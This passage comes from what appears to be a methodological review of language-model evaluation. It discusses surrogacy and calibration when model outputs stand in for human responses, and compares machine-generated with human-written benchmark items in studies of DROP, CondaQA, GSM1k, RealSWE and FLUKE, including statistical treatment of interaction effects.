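The trial measures how access to a model affects people's decisions, but not how those decisions affect outcomes. The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might read the advice with more or less care. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The trial also did not perturb the prompts, so it does not show how an edit's effect on a model carries over to the people using it. Even if a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its users do, changes in its accuracy could still predict changes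 in their decisions. To test this, researchers could randomly assign participants to the original or perturbed version of a system and compare their decisions.

### When model output can stand in for a human response

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to replace some of them with model output. Medicine similarly uses surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as cholesterol, that stand in for outcomes that take longer to observe, such as heart disease. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) applies the theory of surrogates to experiments in which a language model imitates the participants.

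Let $W$ be the version a person sees, $Y$ the person's response, $Y^*$ the model's output and $X$ whatever else the researcher knows about the case. The first condition, surrogacy, is

$$Y \perp W \mid X, Y^* .$$

In words, once we know $X$ and the model's output, knowing which version the person saw doesn't help us predict their response. The other condition, comparability, is that the relationship between the model's output and the human response is the same in the new experiment as in an earlier sample that included people. The two samples must also cover the same range of cases. The model doesn't have to respond as people do, because a researcher can use the earlier sample to learn what human response to expect for each output, a step called calibration, and then apply this to the new outputs.

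The same reasoning applies when people read the model's output. Suppose that in a pilot study, 80% of patients see a doctor when a model recommends it and 40% when it does not. An edit to the prompt lowers the share of patients who get the recommendation from 70% to 60%. If both conditions hold, the share who see a doctor falls from 68% to 64%, so a 10-point drop in recommendations leads to a 4-point drop in doctor visits.

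Now suppose the edit also makes the recommendation sound less urgent, and only 70% of the patients who receive it see a doctor. The share of all patients who see a doctor falls to 58%, a drop of 10 points. The calibrated prediction misses 6 of those points because it uses only whether the model recommended a visit. Benchmarks usually score a reply only as right or wrong, which also leaves out its tone, length and confidence. Surrogacy therefore fails whenever an edit changes one of these and people respond to the change.

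Persson and colleagues tried calibration on real data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. They used 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o mini predicted the share of people who would click on each headline, and the researchers averaged ten predictions.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on clicks (points) | Share of the human effect (%) |
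|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | −0.116 | 100 |
| Model, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39 |
| Model, linear calibration | −0.056 | 48 |
| Model, gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62 |
| Model, random forest | −0.079 | 68 |

The model got the direction of the effect right but badly underestimated its size, and the data don't show that calibration solved this problem. Persson and colleagues report that the two flexible calibration methods, at the bottom of the table, close the gap, because their estimates no longer differ significantly from the human effect. But the better of the two still recovers only about two-thirds of the human effect, and its reported test statistic implies a 95% interval for the shortfall that runs from below zero to more than four-fifths of that effect.

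Randomness in the model's output is one reason for underestimates. In a linear model, calibration on noisy outputs multiplies the estimated effect by

$$R_K = \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2/K},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the model's average output between cases that share the same $X$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between repeated outputs for one case, and $K$ is the number of outputs averaged. If the two variances are equal, a single output per case halves the estimated effect, while averaging ten outputs recovers 91% of it. More outputs cannot repair a failure of surrogacy itself, such as the change of tone in the example.

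Researchers can test surrogacy with earlier experiments that recorded human responses. If the calibration is accurate but the calibrated predictions are still wrong on average for either version, surrogacy has failed. Passing is weaker evidence, because a new kind of edit may influence people in ways earlier edits did not. Persson and colleagues point out that the assumptions are hardest to justify where replacing people would save the most, as with new interventions. Comparability can also fail over time. Frauen and colleagues note that users, models and tasks adapt to one another, so people who have since learnt to distrust a chatbot may respond differently to the same advice a year later.

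A small study with people is most valuable when the change is new and a wrong decision would have serious consequences. Such a study usually measures an early response, such as a click or a choice of treatment. Predicting long-term outcomes requires using that response as a second surrogate. For example, to predict patients' health from a benchmark score, a researcher would have to show that the model's output predicts what patients decide, and that those decisions predict their health.

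## Items generated by machine and items written by people

Machines generated many of the items in the experiments described so far. GSM-Symbolic filled templates with new numbers, a program wrote CLadder's causal questions, and a language model wrote the 70 scenarios in Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination test. People who use a system write their own requests, and an effect found on machine-generated items may not hold for those requests.

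Researchers generate items by machine because it is cheap, they can control exactly what each item contains, and a model can't have memorised a question that did not exist when it was trained. Each method has its own weakness. A template keeps the wording of a human-written problem and computes the correct answer, but it only produces versions of that problem. A program like CLadder's builds whole questions from a formal description that also determines the answers, but its sentences follow a few fixed patterns. A language model can write varied prose about almost anything, but its questions may not make sense and its answers may be wrong, so someone has to check them.

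### Two reading tests rewritten by GPT-4-Turbo

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of DROP and CondaQA, two reading tests written by crowd workers. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, for example to find which kicker scored the most field goals in a game. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a musician's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. CondaQA also includes edited passages that reword the negation, remove it or change what it applies to, for example so that only the car survives.

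Gill and colleagues first prompted the model with the instructions written for crowd workers, but at most 4 of 16 CondaQA questions followed the guidelines. They then split the task into small steps, had the model write several candidates and used further model calls to filter them. One of the researchers reviewed final samples of at least 100 items each and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The share of valid edits ranged from 65.0% (adding a reasoning step to a DROP question) to 98.2% (removing a negation).

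Sixteen language-processing researchers rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The difference was two questions across 31 pairs for CondaQA and one question across 32 pairs for DROP, so the generated questions were about as valid as the human-written ones.

They were also easier for models. The table gives accuracy on CondaQA and a word-overlap score on DROP:

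| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The average gap is 21 points on DROP and 7 on CondaQA. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the generated questions but gained no more from them than the other models did, so it does not seem to have had a special advantage.

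The CondaQA gap is uncertain because, with about 60 questions of each kind, the difference for one model has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Gill and colleagues also conclude that generated items do not preserve the ranking of models, since GPT-4o rose from last place to first. But when they reran CondaQA with a separate conversation for each passage, GPT-4o moved from last to second on the human-written questions alone, so the ranking is too unstable to show much about the effect of who wrote the items. On DROP, the five models kept the same order.

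### Questions chosen to defeat an earlier model

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, let crowd workers submit only questions that BiDAF, an earlier reading model, got wrong. The machine-generated questions did not go through this filter. This difference is a confound, because it could make the human-written questions look harder regardless of whether people or machines write better questions. CondaQA does not appear to have the same problem. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, describe no such filter, and encouraged difficult questions with examples, personal feedback and bonuses of $10 to $15.

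However, the BiDAF filter probably doesn't explain the 21-point gap. Gill and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, all of which had passed the filter, and it scored 83.1. That is close to its 84.8 on the generated questions and far above its 61.7 on the human-written sample in the table.

The sample was also unusual because it consisted of questions for which experts had written harder versions with an extra reasoning step. The harder versions came from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, in which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to existing test items, usually ones that change the correct answer. The experts may have picked difficult questions to edit, or the passages may be difficult. Only a selection of difficult questions would make the comparison unfair, because the generated questions were about the same passages.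 DROP's test set has about 16 questions per passage, so running the models on the other human-written questions about these passages would show which explanation is right.

The two sets also went through different checks. Gill and colleagues kept a generated question only if a researcher judged it valid and at least two of three people agreed on the answer. For the DROP test set, Dua and colleagues collected extra answers but removed only the 0.7% of questions that workers marked as invalid. Removing questions that people disagree about tends to make a test easier, so the stricter check probably made the generated set easier. In CondaQA, most of the human-written questions had also passed a check that required at least four of five people to agree, and the gap between the two sets was only a third as large as in DROP.

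The writers also had different goals. The crowd workers were encouraged to write challenging questions, while Gill and colleagues refined their prompts for validity and acknowledge that this may have made the questions easier. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18. The study therefore shows that a sensible procedure for generating valid questions can produce an easier test, but not that a language model given the same goals and checks as the crowd workers would still write easier questions.

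Checking also reduces the savings. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers to the generated questions, or about $1.40 each. Dua and colleagues had spent about $60,000 on 96,567 questions, including validation, or about 62 cents each.

### New mathematics problems written by people

An experiment can also keep people as the writers and test whether new items are harder. In 2024, when many researchers suspected that GSM8K's test questions had leaked into training data, the data company Scale AI commissioned a new set called GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that people wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K examples and aimed for a given number of solution steps. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer.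 Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, so the researchers discarded some problems to match the sizes, which left 1,205.

"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports two tests with people of how closely its new, human-written problems match those in GSM8K. When shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Given 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones.

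Model accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. For a model that scores 80%, the difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the largest drops were not due to chance. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to lose more, which suggests partial memorisation. There were exceptions, and Zhang and colleagues think some developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen model versions by their GSM8K scores.

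Phi-2 lost 6% on GSM1k but 20.3 points in Długosz and colleagues' rerun of GSM-Symbolic. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the experiments used different prompts and original problems. Still, GSM1k matched the size of the original answers, while GSM-Symbolic's variants contained larger numbers. The larger drop on GSM-Symbolic therefore fits the earlier evidence that arithmetic was Phi-2's weak point.

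These results are now mostly of historical interest. They cover models available up to July 2024, and later work found that strong models score close to the maximum on GSM-Symbolic, whose problems have the same style. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish the problems by June 2025, and a public set can leak as GSM8K did.

### Formal software issues rewritten as user requests

In software, benchmark items differ from real requests even when people wrote both. SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks, uses bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A coding agent reads the report and changes the program, and automatic tests check the result. The reports are often long and formal, while people typing to a coding agent tend to be brief.

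*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) rewrote such reports to resemble what developers type. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) say in *RealSWE* that this rewriting changed several properties of the text at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the agents. *RealSWE* varies the information in a request separately from its style.

Kim, Gwon and their colleagues started with 718 opening requests from real sessions. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor addition such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark reports were this sparse. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each report by type of information and rewrote them in a casual style. All versions of a task kept the same tests.

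On 381 tasks, the average success rate of seven models was 6.4 percentage points lower when they received the user-style requests. The average drop was 9.1 points for fixing faults and 3.7 for adding features. Missing information seems to account for most of the drop. Stating the desired behaviour raised success at fixing faults by 8 points, and explaining the motivation raised success at adding features by up to 7. Including steps for reproducing a fault made no measurable difference, and style had only small effects that varied between models.

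People wrote the original reports, but GPT-5.4 wrote the imitations of user requests, so the main comparison changes the information, the style and the author together. Rewriting a report in a casual style also replaces a human author's wording with GPT-5.4's, and the small effect of doing so is some evidence that the change of author matters little. Having developers describe some of the same tasks in their own words would be a better check. The experiment also covers only the opening message, whereas a real user can supply a missing detail when the agent asks.

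### A different score and a different effect

So far, the question has been whether models score differently on items from different sources. Someone who wants to apply a perturbation result to human-written items needs to know whether the *effect of the edit* differs. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Items | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 88 | 80 | 8 |
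| Human-written | 70 | 67 | 3 |

The interaction is the difference between the two drops:

$$\Delta_S - \Delta_H = (88-80)-(70-67) = 5 \text{ points}.$$

The synthetic originals are 18 points easier, but this figure alone reveals nothing about the interaction. If accuracy on the human-written items had fallen from 70% to 62%, the originals would still differ by 18 points and the interaction would be zero. If both sets had started at 80% and fallen to 72% and 77%, the originals would not differ at all and the interaction would still be 5. (In log-odds, the losses are 0.61 and 0.14, so the edit does more harm to the synthetic items on that scale too.)

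An interaction is also harder to measure precisely than a single drop. With 100 items of each kind and the same variation in scores as in the 100-item example at the start, the standard error is 4.2 points for each drop and 6.0 points for the interaction. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point interaction then runs from about −7 to 17 points. A study would need roughly 1,100 items of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size.

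Gill and colleagues' DROP results suggest that the effect of an edit need not depend on the starting score. They report how often a model answered both a question and its harder version correctly. For GPT-4o, that share was 27.7 points below its score on the human-written questions and 24.8 points below its score on the generated ones, although the two starting scores were very different. For Llama 3.3, the gaps were 22.5 and 44.6 points. These comparisons are rough because the two measures use different scoring rules, each share is based on about 50 pairs of questions, and people edited the human-written questions while GPT-4-Turbo edited its own.

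### A crossed design

The 5-point difference between synthetic and human-written sets might not come from who wrote the items, because such sets usually also differ in topic, length, difficulty and how the items were checked. To isolate the effect of who wrote them, a researcher can have people and models write up the same underlying problems.

The researcher starts with specifications that fix the content and correct answer of each problem but not its wording. A specification gives the quantities and operations for a mathematics problem, or the fault and the tests for a software task. For each specification, a person and a language model, each chosen at random from several, write their own version of the problem. Both get the same instructions about difficulty and the same chances to revise, and no older model screens their work. Judges check each version without knowing who or what wrote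 it. If either version fails, the researcher drops both, so the two sets still contain the same problems.

The researcher only then assigns the edits, randomizing separately within the human-written and machine-written items. In each group, a random half gets the targeted edit and the rest get a baseline perturbation of the same size. The model under test answers every item before and after its edit. Random assignment prevents anyone from choosing the items that best suit an edit, which may have happened with the human-written DROP sample.

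Let $Y_j(a,e)$ be the model's score on problem $j$ when the author is $a$ ($S$ for a language model, $H$ for a person) and $e$ is 0 for the original text and 1 for the text after the targeted edit. The estimand is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl(\bigl[Y_j(S,0)-Y_j(S,1)\bigr]-\bigl[Y_j(H,0)-Y_j(H,1)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The texts that received the targeted edit were chosen at random, so each half of the experiment estimates the average drop for its source. The baseline perturbation helps explain why the two drops differ. If it lowers the score by 6 points on the machine-written texts and 1 point on the human-written ones, the targeted edit's drops of 8 and 3 are each 2 points larger than the baseline drops. The whole 5-point interaction would then come from the machine-written texts being more sensitive to any edit.

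Even this design estimates the effect of particular authors. "Written by a language model" is a compound treatment, since another model or prompt could produce quite different texts. It is therefore important to use several human writers and several machine writers. The choice of specifications also limits the conclusion. To predict the effect on real requests, the researcher would have to draw the specifications from such requests or reweight the results to match the mix of requests in use.

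### Edits written by a model and checked by people

A language model may also edit an item that a person wrote. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make small changes to existing test items, such as misspellings, negations and rewrites into Singaporean English. It produced about 100 variants for each kind of edit on each of six tasks.

For the four classification tasks, a program first discarded edits that changed too much text. Four crowd workers then checked whether each variant contained the intended change and still read fluently. For most kinds of edit, 70% to 90% of the variants remained. Workers next chose the correct answer without knowing the original one. This step is necessary because an edit such as "no one loves dogs" can reverse the right answer. Otmakhova and colleagues rejected variants that the workers found ambiguous. For mathematics and instruction-following,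 the researchers skipped the fluency check and judged the answers themselves.

Human checks prevent many wrong answer keys, but they also change the estimand to the average effect of edits that GPT-4o can write and people accept. If people reject more negations than misspellings, comparing the two edits also compares two differently selected sets of items. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the edits only on items where both versions passed the check.

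When GPT-4o edits a human-written item, only the variant contains machine-written wording. Otmakhova and colleagues found that models were more sensitive to fluent changes in syntax and style, and especially to negation, than to corruptions such as swapped letters. A change of style usually replaces more of the text than a swapped letter does, so a GPT-4o paraphrase that replaces as much text as the style change would be a useful baseline.

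FLUKE's "unrobustness" score is the rate at which answers flip between right and wrong, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. In a task of finding the names of people, places and organisations, replacing names with ones from less represented regions produced the most "unrobustness". But in most of these cases, the new names were easier for the models to identify, and the change in accuracy would have shown this improvement.

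Researchers could test whether machine-written edits have the same effect as human ones by having people and a language model make the same kind of edit to the same items. Gardner and colleagues advise against letting people see a model's answers while they write, because their edits may drift towards weaknesses specific to that model. Their experts needed 1 to 3 minutes per edit on most datasets, so 300 human-written edits would take 5 to 15 hours.
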